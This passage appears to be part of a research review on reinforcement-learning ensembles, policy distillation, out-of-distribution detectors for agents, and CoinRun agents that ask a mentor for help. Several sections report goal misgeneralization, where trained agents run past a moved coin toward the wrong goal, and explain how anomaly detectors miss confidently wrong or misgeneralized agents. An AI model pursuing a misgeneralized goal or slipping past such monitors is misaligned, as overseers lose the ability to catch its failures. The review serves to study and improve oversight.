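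Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that training an ensemble on shared experience can make its individual members much worse, even though each member can learn from everything the others do. They trained ensembles of ten agents to play 55 Atari games and to move four simulated bodies. One randomly chosen member controlled each episode, and all ten learned from the combined data. They compared the members with a single agent that had the same total amount of experience and the same network size.

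The individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and on three of the four bodies. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the difference was about 3,000 points when the agents could store only 200,000 steps of experience, a fifth of the usual number. Lin and colleagues chose this limit because it made the effect easier to see. Letting the members vote on actions, or averaging their actions, recovered much of the loss and often all of it. In most of the Atari games where the ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members did worse than that agent, so the advantage came mainly from voting rather than better exploration.

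They attribute this to each member producing only a tenth of its own training data. If a member overestimates an action's value, it will try the action when it is in control and can learn from the result. The other members may never try that action, so their data may not correct the mistake.

To test this, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data. One agent controlled 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The 10% agent did much worse, with a gap about as large as the one between the single agent and the ensemble's members. Since both agents saw the same data, the amount of exploration could not explain the gap. The ensemble's members did better than the 10% agent, though, which suggests that the variety of their data helped.

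Several simple remedies failed or had drawbacks. Storing more experience helped on some simulated bodies but not reliably in Atari. Drawing at least half of each member's training batches from its own play did not help. Smaller ensembles and shared network layers improved the members but made them more alike and reduced the benefit of voting.

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, cross-ensemble representation learning (CERL), keeps the networks separate but makes each one predict the values of all the members. Let $Q_i^j$ be network $i$'s prediction for member $j$. After an action $a$ with reward $r$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, CERL computes one target for each member $j$:

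$$y_j = r + \gamma\,\bar Q_j^j(s', a'_j)$$

Here $a'_j$ is the action member $j$ would take next, and $\bar Q_j^j$ is a slowly updated copy of its own value estimate. Every network $i$ then moves its prediction $Q_i^j(s,a)$ towards $y_j$. Only $Q_i^i$ guides member $i$'s behaviour. The other predictions are meant to help its network learn features useful for a wider range of behaviour. In Atari, CERL added at most 5% to the number of parameters. It reduced the loss on Humanoid from about 3,000 points to about 500. Ensembles trained with CERL gave the best results in both domains when their members acted together.

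It is unclear how much this performance loss affects EDE. The loss also appeared in ensembles of QR-DQN agents, but in those ensembles a single agent controlled each episode. EDE's heads share most of their network and jointly determine each action, and Lin and colleagues leave that arrangement for future work. LEEP avoids the problem by training each policy only on its own play, but this gives each policy less experience to learn from.

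Later studies have looked for a useful amount of diversity. In *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) trained parallel agents to specialize so that they would collect less redundant data. The results were promising compared with identical agents. In *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026) studied a leading policy that learns from its own data and that of five others. They reweighted the others' data by how likely the leader was to take the same actions. When the policies diverged, a few samples received most of the weight.

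On a task with a simulated robot hand, the effective sample size of the other policies' data for training the leader was about 2% of its nominal size. Penalizing those policies' KL divergence from the leader raised this to between 76% and 94%, depending on the strength of the penalty. The full method also rewards the policies for remaining distinguishable, so that they do not all collect the same data. It raised the score on a difficult two-armed task from 5.1 to 35.3, but made no significant difference on two of the six hand and arm tasks.

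## Averaging copies distilled from one trained agent

Ensembles need a lot of play when every member has to learn by trial and error. LEEP divides the available play among its policies, which leaves each with less experience, while ExpGen gives every policy a full share, which multiplies the total. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Zanger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less play. It trains one agent, teaches that agent's behaviour to several new networks, and acts on the average of their outputs.

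Training a new network to reproduce an existing policy is known as policy distillation. The existing policy is the teacher and the new network is the student. The method works as follows:

1. Train one agent by RL on the training contexts.
2. Let it act in those contexts, and record the states and its output in each one.
3. Create $N$ students with different random initial weights, and train each to reproduce the recorded outputs.
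4. At test time, average the students' outputs and act on the result.

In the simplest version, a student $\pi_\theta$ minimizes its average squared difference from the teacher $\pi_\beta$ over the $n$ states in the dataset $D$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in D}\left(\pi_\theta(s) - \pi_\beta(s)\right)^2$$

The students don't need rewards or play of their own, and they all learn from the same dataset, so adding a student requires only more computation. In one of the experiments, training a teacher took about two hours on a desktop computer and distilling a student took about ten minutes. Distilling ten students therefore took less time than training a second teacher would have.

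Lyle and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single student sometimes does better than its teacher in new contexts. One explanation is that an RL agent learns from targets that keep shifting as its policy changes, while a student has fixed targets from the start. Weltevrede and colleagues consider the theory behind this explanation weak and offer an alternative based on symmetry.

### A bound based on symmetry

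Their example is Reacher, in which a two-jointed robot arm has to move its hand to a target. The context is the position of the shoulder, which can be anywhere on a circle around the target. The arm always starts in the same pose relative to the shoulder and the target. Rotating the scene about the target doesn't change which torques the joints should apply, so one solution works for every context. But the network receives only the coordinates of the shoulder, elbow and hand, so it has to learn from examples that rotation makes no difference.

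Let $G$ be the set of all rotations and $B$ the rotations that occur in training, such as 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The theorem measures how well $B$ covers $G$ by

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert$$

Here $\psi(g)$ is the matrix that applies rotation $g$ to a state, and the norm is the greatest distance between the two rotated versions of any state of length 1. $\kappa$ is the greatest distance any rotation can be from its nearest training rotation. Two rotations that differ by an angle $\delta$ are $2\sin(\delta/2)$ apart. With four evenly spaced training rotations, every rotation is within 45° of one of them, so $\kappa$ is about 0.77. It is about 1.41 with two training rotations and 0.39 with eight.

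Theorem 1 bounds the difference between the optimal return $J^*$ and the return $\hat J$ of an ensemble of $N$ students in the test contexts. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J^* - \hat J \le \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\right)}\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2(\epsilon)}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

The constants $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the rewards, transitions and the ensemble's actions can change with the state. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network architecture, the dataset and the states the optimal policy visits in the test, and $C_2$ also depends on how the initial weights are distributed.

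The proof has three steps:

1. An infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks has an average output that follows a known formula. Gerken and Kessel used it in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) to show that rotating the input changes this average by at most $\kappa$ times a constant. After full training, the average matches the teacher on every training state. Every test state is a rotated training state, so the average is within $\kappa C_1$ of the correct action there too, with $C_1$ depending on the state at this step.
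2. A real ensemble is a random sample of $N$ such networks. The variance of an average of $N$ independent outputs is $1/N$ of the variance of one, so its typical distance from the infinite average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.
3. If the ensemble's actions are close to the optimal ones and everything changes smoothly, the ensemble cannot lose much return. This step supplies the factor in front.

Adding members reduces only the second term. If all the students extrapolate wrongly in the same way between two training rotations, their average will be wrong too.

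### Which assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the symmetry is exact and that the dataset contains every training state under every rotation in $B$. The networks must be infinitely wide and output a single number. The teacher must be optimal in the training contexts but can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. Rewards, transitions and policies must be smooth enough that $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi) < 1$.

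Reacher satisfies the symmetry assumption, and Weltevrede and colleagues wrote an optimal teacher for it by hand. The experiment fits the other assumptions less well because the students' three hidden layers have only 64, 64 and 32 units, the policy outputs two torques, and the reward jumps when the hand reaches the target.

The smoothness condition is also strict. If an arm at rest stays at rest when it applies no torque, two arms resting in different positions stay equally far apart, so $L_T$ is at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_\pi$ would have to be below about 0.01, so the action could hardly depend on the state. A policy that smooth could not imitate the handwritten teacher, which applies a torque of −2 at the shoulder for 12 steps and then switches to +2.

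Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that lowering an upper bound may not improve actual performance, because the bound could be too loose to be informative. Researchers can therefore use the theorem to decide what to try, but they need experiments to show whether that works.

### More copies or more contexts

In Reacher, they varied the number of students and the number of training rotations separately. These are average returns over 20 runs:

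| Training rotations | $\kappa$ | Students | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

The training return was 1.16 or 1.17 in every case, so the results differed only on new shoulder positions. When trained on four rotations, a single student had a test return 0.39 below its training return. Averaging ten students closed about a fifth of that gap, and averaging a hundred closed about half. A single student trained on eight rotations closed most of it, so adding four rotations helped more than adding 99 students.

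The gains from extra students don't follow the $1/\sqrt N$ term in the bound very closely. The measured gain was 0.08 from one student to ten and 0.12 from ten to a hundred. Over the same two steps, the term falls from 1 to 0.32 and then to 0.1, so if the gains were proportional to its decrease, the first would be about three times the second.

Extra contexts may be unavailable, however, while more students can always be trained. One can also collect more varied data from the existing contexts. In a harder version of Reacher, the arm's starting pose varied as well as the shoulder position. A single student trained on the teacher's trajectories in four training contexts had a test return of 0.39. Weltevrede and colleagues then added 12 trajectories by starting the arm at each shoulder position in the poses from the other three contexts. This completed the set of 90° rotations and raised the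 test return to 0.48. Adding 12 trajectories from random starting poses instead gave 0.49, so the extra data did not need to complete the symmetry. Both larger datasets had four times as many trajectories as the original, though, so some of the gain may come from quantity rather than variety.

### Four Rooms

The second test used Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent goes through doorways to reach a goal. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The contexts differ in the positions of the doorways and the goal, and in the agent's starting position and direction. There were 200 training contexts and 200 test contexts, and no obvious symmetry connects the contexts. The teachers were PPO agents that did not always succeed even in training.

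The varied data came from Explore-Go, a training method by Weltevrede and colleagues in which a separate policy explores for a random number of steps before the agent takes over. These exploration steps count towards the total used for training but do not train the agent directly, although they can train the explorer. Because the agent learns from its own actions and only its starting states change, Explore-Go works with algorithms like PPO that cannot easily learn from another policy's actions.

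The teachers trained with Explore-Go for 8 million steps. Weltevrede and colleagues then made three datasets of 500,000 states for each of 20 teachers:

- **Teacher:** states the teacher visits from the ordinary starting positions.
- **Explore-Go:** states the teacher visits after 0 to 49 steps of exploration.
- **Mixed:** half from the teacher's play and half from the explorer's.

The students learned to match the teacher's action probabilities. In the test, the agent always took the action with the highest probability, so it could not benefit from moving at random when unsure.

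The teachers' average return was 0.92 in the training contexts and 0.74 in the test contexts. With every dataset, ten students together matched the teachers' return in training and did better than one student in the test. Both varied datasets gave significantly better test results than data from the teacher's ordinary play. Ten students distilled on the Explore-Go data also did significantly better in the test than the teacher. For the mixed data, the test returns appear to be 0.72 for one student and 0.84 for ten. If so, a single student did no better than the teacher there, and the improvement came from averaging.

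Collecting the Explore-Go dataset took about a million steps, about half of which were exploration steps taken before the recorded trajectories. The total is around 12% of the steps used to train the teacher, and it is the same for one student or ten. Weltevrede and colleagues did not compare the result with an ensemble of ten separately trained agents, which would have taken 80 million steps to train.

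A student trained only on the teacher's usual route has little data on what to do after it makes a mistake. Similarly, Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, found that students distilled only on their teacher's trajectories did worse when they had to act on their own. In Spigler's method, the student collects the data during distillation and also learns from the rewards.

Varied states help only if the student also learns good actions for them. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with behaviour cloning, in which the student copies the actions recorded in the dataset without access to what the teacher would have done. In the mixed dataset, half of those actions came from an explorer that was not trying to reach the goal. A single cloned network had a test return of 0.15, and an ensemble of ten had 0.20. The ensemble still scored 0.91 in the training contexts, so performance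 suffered almost entirely in new ones. Distillation did well on the same states because it used the teacher's probabilities even where the explorer had chosen the action. On the Explore-Go data, where every recorded action was the teacher's, an ensemble of ten cloned networks did significantly better than a single network cloned from the teacher's ordinary play.

### Better averages without informative disagreement

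The ensemble in Four Rooms does better than one student because some of the students' errors cancel. Averaging suits that purpose, although LEEP did better with a maximum, which preserves actions that only a minority of members favor. The ensemble doesn't measure uncertainty, and it doesn't explore, stop or ask for help when the students disagree.

A gain from averaging therefore doesn't show that disagreement can identify mistakes. Suppose a mouse reaches a junction with two directions and takes whichever has the higher probability. The probability that a student gives to the correct direction varies between students, roughly in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Consider one junction where the curve is centred on 0.55 and another where it is centred on 0.45:

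| Centre | Spread between students | One student is wrong | Average of 10 is wrong | Average of 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 40% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 60% | 79% | 99.4% |

Averaging helps at the first junction and hurts at the second. If junctions of the first kind are more common, the ensemble will do better overall. But the spread is the same at both, so the mouse could not use an alarm based on disagreement to tell which junction it was at.

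In the theorem, the spread between students determines the $1/\sqrt N$ term, and the $\kappa$ term covers the error they share. Spread may still be a useful warning if it tends to be larger in states far from the training data, where shared errors are probably also more common. Testing this would require comparing the spread before correct and incorrect actions, but Weltevrede and colleagues measured only returns.

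Their students are also likely to agree, because they have the same architecture, learn from the same data and copy the same teacher. If the teacher makes a mistake in a training context, all the students learn the same mistake. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger (2026) hypothesizes that an ensemble's value for estimating uncertainty depends on the quality of its diversity as well as its size. Ensembles whose members had different architectures gave more robust uncertainty signals and explored better. Copies that differ only in their random initialization could be good enough for averaging but still estimate uncertainty poorly.

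The copies are also likely to inherit the teacher's goal. If the teacher learned to head for the upper right corner because the cheese was always there, a student could learn to seek the cheese instead, but nothing in the recorded actions favours that goal. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, averaging might make the mouse reach the empty corner more reliably by removing wrong turns that differ between copies. Separately trained agents would at least have a chance to learn different goals.

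## Detecting unfamiliar observations and dynamics

Averaging several networks can improve an agent's actions without showing when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to give that warning. It computes an anomaly score at every time step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a trained agent for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad.

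The agent receives eight numbers: the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires one of three engines or none. The detectors learned normal flight from 30 recordings of up to 500 steps each. Mittag and colleagues then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through an episode and checked whether the detectors' scores rose.

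### What each kind of detector measures

The simplest signal of unfamiliarity is the policy's entropy, but it can be high in a familiar situation where two actions are equally good, and close to zero in a situation the agent has never seen. OOD-RL-Bench does not test policy entropy.

Another option is to measure how much several value networks or policies disagree. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) trained several DQNs from different random weights and used the standard deviation of their value estimates as the anomaly score.

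Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of outputs from one network. Dropout sets some of the network's internal signals to zero at random during training, which reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and passes the same input through the network several times, with different signals missing each time. The variance of the outputs is the score. A variant called DropConnect removes random connections instead of signals.

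Density detectors model the states that the agent normally visits, without using the policy. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at every recorded state and sums the bumps, so the total is low far from all recorded states. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average state, relative to the normal variation.

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the lander fires its main engine and keeps falling, the prediction will be wrong even if every value the agent observes is ordinary. The best-known detector that uses a dynamics model is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023.

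OOD-RL-Bench also includes an autoencoder, which compresses each observation and measures the error in its reconstruction, and a detector that computes summary statistics over a short window of time. CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, adds up small deviations until their total becomes significant. The last of the eight detectors estimates how quickly similar trajectories diverge.

### Scores from an ensemble of dynamics models

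Suppose $M$ models predict the next state as $\hat s^{(1)}, \dots, \hat s^{(M)}$, with average $\bar s$. The disagreement score in OOD-RL-Bench is their variance:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat s^{(m)} - \bar s\right\rVert^2$$

PEDM compares the predictions with the state $s_{t+1}$ that actually follows. Each of its models outputs a probability distribution, from which PEDM draws $K$ samples, and the score is the smallest squared error of any sample:

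$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}\right\rVert^2$$

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used the average absolute distance between the samples and the outcome. These scores can differ greatly. Here are three cases in which three models each make one prediction of the lander's height:

| Predictions | Actual height | Disagreement | PEDM | Average distance |
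|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 8.0 | 0.007 | 3.61 | 2.0 |
| 8.0, 10.0, 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |

A sudden increase in gravity could produce the middle row. The models all learned from flights with normal gravity, so they all predict the motion expected under normal gravity, and disagreement stays low. Disagreement may rise later if the change pushes the lander into states where the models have little data. In the bottom row, the state is unfamiliar but one prediction happens to be right, which is enough to give PEDM a score of zero.

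### AUROC, false alarms and delay

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. A detector no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so it does not directly measure how often an alarm would sound. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps that trigger the alarm, and the delay is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm.

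Suppose the scores on normal steps follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores on anomalous steps follow the same curve with mean 2.33. AUROC is then 0.95. The threshold determines what this means in practice:

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 500 normal steps | Anomalous steps detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125 | 95% |
| 1% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 8% |

Even with a false alarm rate of 1% per step, fewer than one normal episode in 100 would finish without a false alarm if the steps were independent. Detecting only 8% of anomalous steps may still be acceptable for a persistent fault, since the first alarm would come after about 12 steps on average. Real scores are correlated from one step to the next, so the wait could be much longer.

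Scores can also drift during an episode in which nothing is wrong. The detector based on diverging trajectories had an AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But its AUROC was also 0.81 on flights with no fault, because its scores rise late in the flight. To correct for this, they compared each anomalous step with the same step of a normal flight from the same starting conditions, and the AUROC fell to 0.54.

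### Nine faults in LunarLander

The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false alarm rate is for a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. The delay uses the detector's own threshold, set on normal flights, and cannot exceed 334 steps:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
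| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings (regime switch) | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine command stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
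| Readings delayed | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Corrupted readings and regime switches are easy to detect. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a state the lander was in up to ten steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. The AUROC for the stuck engine is good, but catching 95% of the anomalous steps would mean raising false alarms on half of the normal ones.

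The kernel density detector responds to the unusual states that the stuck engine causes rather than to the fault itself, and by the time the lander reaches those states, recovery may be harder. PEDM is at a disadvantage here because the recordings contain the action the policy chose, not the one the engine carried out.

PEDM's long delays come largely from its threshold, which is the highest score it gave to the normal data held back for calibration. A fault can raise the score above its usual level but still leave it below the threshold. For enlarged movements, the detector based on window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM, at 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

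Detection also depends on the strength of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 for movements 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues enlarged them by only 15%.

Averaged over all nine faults, AUROC was 0.874 for PEDM and 0.720 for disagreement between dynamics models. Disagreement was not the best detector for any fault. These results fit the example above, in which the models agree on a prediction that has become wrong. However, the ranking comes from a single trained agent in one game, and Mittag and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a general conclusion about the detectors.

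### Earlier results with ensembles

Ensembles did better in the 2021 studies. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed the physics of two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, their ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.88 over five trials, and a best of 0.993, when the pole was four times its usual length. In Pong, it reached 0.91 on blurred images.

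In the same year, Danesh and Fern tested ensembles of dynamics models in seven environments, including LunarLander and several simulated walking robots. Their main model predicts a distribution for each reading from earlier ones. Using five models instead of one raised the average AUROC in every environment, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 in Acrobot and from 0.78 to 0.85 in Walker2D. Danesh and Fern attribute the gain to the ensemble's handling of epistemic uncertainty, but their score measures how far predictions are from the outcome, so better predictions could also explain it.

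False alarms occurred on roughly 10% of normal steps, or about 50 times in a 500-step episode. Danesh and Fern call this rate far too high for practical use and say it needs to fall by orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests used faults that are independent from step to step or that stay constant. A smudge on a camera lens instead causes errors that resemble one another over time. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with noise of the form

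$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. In their experiments, some noise was present from the start, and the fault was a change from independent to correlated noise. PEDM was close to chance in most cases, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. Each individual error is no more surprising than before, so a detector that looks at one transition at a time has little to go on.

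Their own detector, DEXTER, extracts hundreds of statistics from each ten-step window. It then uses isolation forests, which score a data point by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. With medium observation noise in CartPole, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and PEDM had 0.60. When both used CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm, DEXTER took 13 steps and PEDM took 133.

PEDM did much better than DEXTER on sudden, severe faults. When Nasvytis and colleagues added strong noise to CartPole's actions, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for DEXTER, and detected the noise in under two steps. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

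### DEEDEE, RAPT and ACTI

Later detectors need less computation or give better alarms than ensembles of dynamics models. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, October 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two for each reading. One is the average over the window, and the other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

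DEEDEE beat PEDM in 11 of 12 tests with correlated observation noise, although the paper's text reports 12 wins. It also won all 12 tests with noise in the state. On severe faults in Reacher, a robot-arm task, PEDM did far better in four of five cases, with AUROCs of at least 0.95 against at most 0.72 for DEEDEE. DEEDEE can therefore detect slow or correlated changes with little compute, but it does not replace a dynamics model.

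*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, February 2026) monitors a real humanoid robot 50 times per second. A recurrent network, trained on normal movement in simulation, outputs an expected value and a variance for each sensor reading. RAPT raises an alarm if any single reading is too unlikely or if the readings are too unlikely on average. Checking single readings helps because a fault in one joint could go unnoticed in an average over the whole body.

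In simulation, RAPT had an AUROC of 0.92 and the strongest baseline had 0.77. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes, RAPT detected 72% of faults and the baseline detected 38%. Two detectors can thus differ more in the share of faults they detect at a usable threshold than in AUROC.

On the real robot, RAPT combined with a simple check for out-of-range readings caught 56 of 63 anomalous runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. With so few normal runs, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Deep SVDD, a baseline, raised false alarms in nine of the same 15 runs. Munn and colleagues did not test an ensemble. They argue that ensembles can be too slow for this kind of control and may miss a change in the environment when the policy is confidently wrong.

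ACTI does have a direct comparison with ensembles. In November 2026, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it against 14 other detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. ACTI trains one model $q_f$ to predict the next state and another, $q_r$, to work backwards to the previous one. It compares how likely each model finds the observed step:

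$$i_t = \ln q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \ln q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal value at that point in the episode, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. These are the averages over all six environments:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) | Time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
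| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |

ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping the backward model, because a version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised alarms two steps sooner. For faults of medium strength, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, far more than any other part of the method they tested.

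The table covers noise, missing readings, regime switches and stuck actuators because these were the only faults whose strength the researchers could reliably control in every environment. Three of the four were easy to detect in OOD-RL-Bench. On delayed readings in LunarLander, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68, so that problem remains unsolved.

PEDM's delay is also much shorter here than in OOD-RL-Bench, where it averaged at least 115 steps for every fault. The main reason is probably a lower threshold, which 5% of normal steps exceed. As a result, both PEDM and ACTI raise about 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step episode.

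### Unfamiliar and unsafe

An anomaly score measures how different a situation is from normal data, but whether the agent should stop depends on how likely it is to fail if it continues and how bad a failure would be, as in the earlier choice between staying and switching. Two kinds of novelty could have the same anomaly score even if the agent is likely to fail in one and unlikely to fail in the other.

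Detectors can raise alarms over harmless novelty. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues added the noise, missing readings, shuffling, shifts and delays to the recordings after the flights. The lander had flown exactly as usual, so an AUROC of 0.999 on those recordings does not show that the detector can identify danger. A real sensor fault would reach the policy and might cause a crash, but the benchmark does not measure how often that happens. Operators may also learn to ignore alarms if too many are unnecessary.

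Danesh and Fern did run the agent with the faults, so their results allow a comparison of detection and harm. These are averages over four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of change to the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity:

| Environment | Normal return | Return, sensor faults | Return, changed dynamics | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 214 | 147 | 104 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
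| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,896 | 1,539 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,186 | 2,009 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The changes that did more damage were harder to detect, and the same was true on average in the other four environments. This partly reflects how strong Danesh and Fern made each fault, so it isn't a general law. But it shows that a situation can look less unusual than another and still be more dangerous.

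An agent can also fail without any sign of uncertainty. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested their detectors on versions of each task in which the trained agent failed. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, the highest AUROC for any method was 0.727, and the highest for the ensemble was 0.619. The networks were often about as certain in the versions where the agent failed as in the original task. Because the researchers tested only versions that caused failure, their results do not show how often harmless changes would have caused an alarm.

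Some failures occur in familiar situations. Keshari's PPO agents, for example, failed on many of the Heist levels they had trained on, and a detector that had learned those levels as normal would have no basis for flagging them.

Two mice can train in the same mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and learn different goals. One learns to find the cheese and the other learns to go to the corner. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, walls and moves work as before, so a good dynamics model makes no unusual errors. A density detector might respond to the cheese's new position. But both mice see the same first image, and if they followed the same paths in training, the detector has the same data on each. It must therefore give that image the same score for both mice, even though only the second will go to the empty corner.

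## A CoinRun agent that asks for help when the coin has moved

An agent with the wrong goal could still be useful if it asked for help before that goal caused harm. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, a platform game where Langosco and colleagues had shown that agents run past a coin that has moved.

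### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Memorization is unlikely to be the cause, because the agents trained on so many levels.

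Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced these failures, and moving it in more levels reduced them further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) moved the coin more often but less far, spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The agent learned to find coins anywhere.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a policy that always moves right and jumps at random got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards may explain the entire difference. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with an estimate of how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents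 missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some effect on their behaviour.

PPO also trains a value estimate, which predicts future reward. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to this estimate, so a warning based on it would probably have missed the coin too. The estimate was highest when the agent was at the end wall, but the policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times.

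### Five signals from the action probabilities

Trinh and colleagues trained one PPO agent on ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the first agent's action for that one time step.

The researchers plotted the average reward against the ask-for-help rate, the share of time steps on which the agent asks for help. One method is better than another if it earns more reward at the same ask-for-help rate. The researchers did not subtract the cost of a supervisor's time from the reward because that cost varies between applications.

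The first group of methods uses the agent's action distribution. The network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The agent draws its action from these probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tested five rules, under which the agent asks for help if:

1. the highest probability is below a threshold;
2. the highest logit is below a threshold;
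3. the probability of the action it has drawn is below a threshold;
4. the logit of the action it has drawn is below a threshold;
5. the entropy of the distribution is above a threshold.

Logits and probabilities can give different answers, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Here are three cases with three actions:

| Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit | Entropy (nats) |
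|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 0) | 0.73 | 5 | 0.61 |
| (2, 1, −3) | 0.73 | 2 | 0.61 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.33 | 5 | 1.10 |

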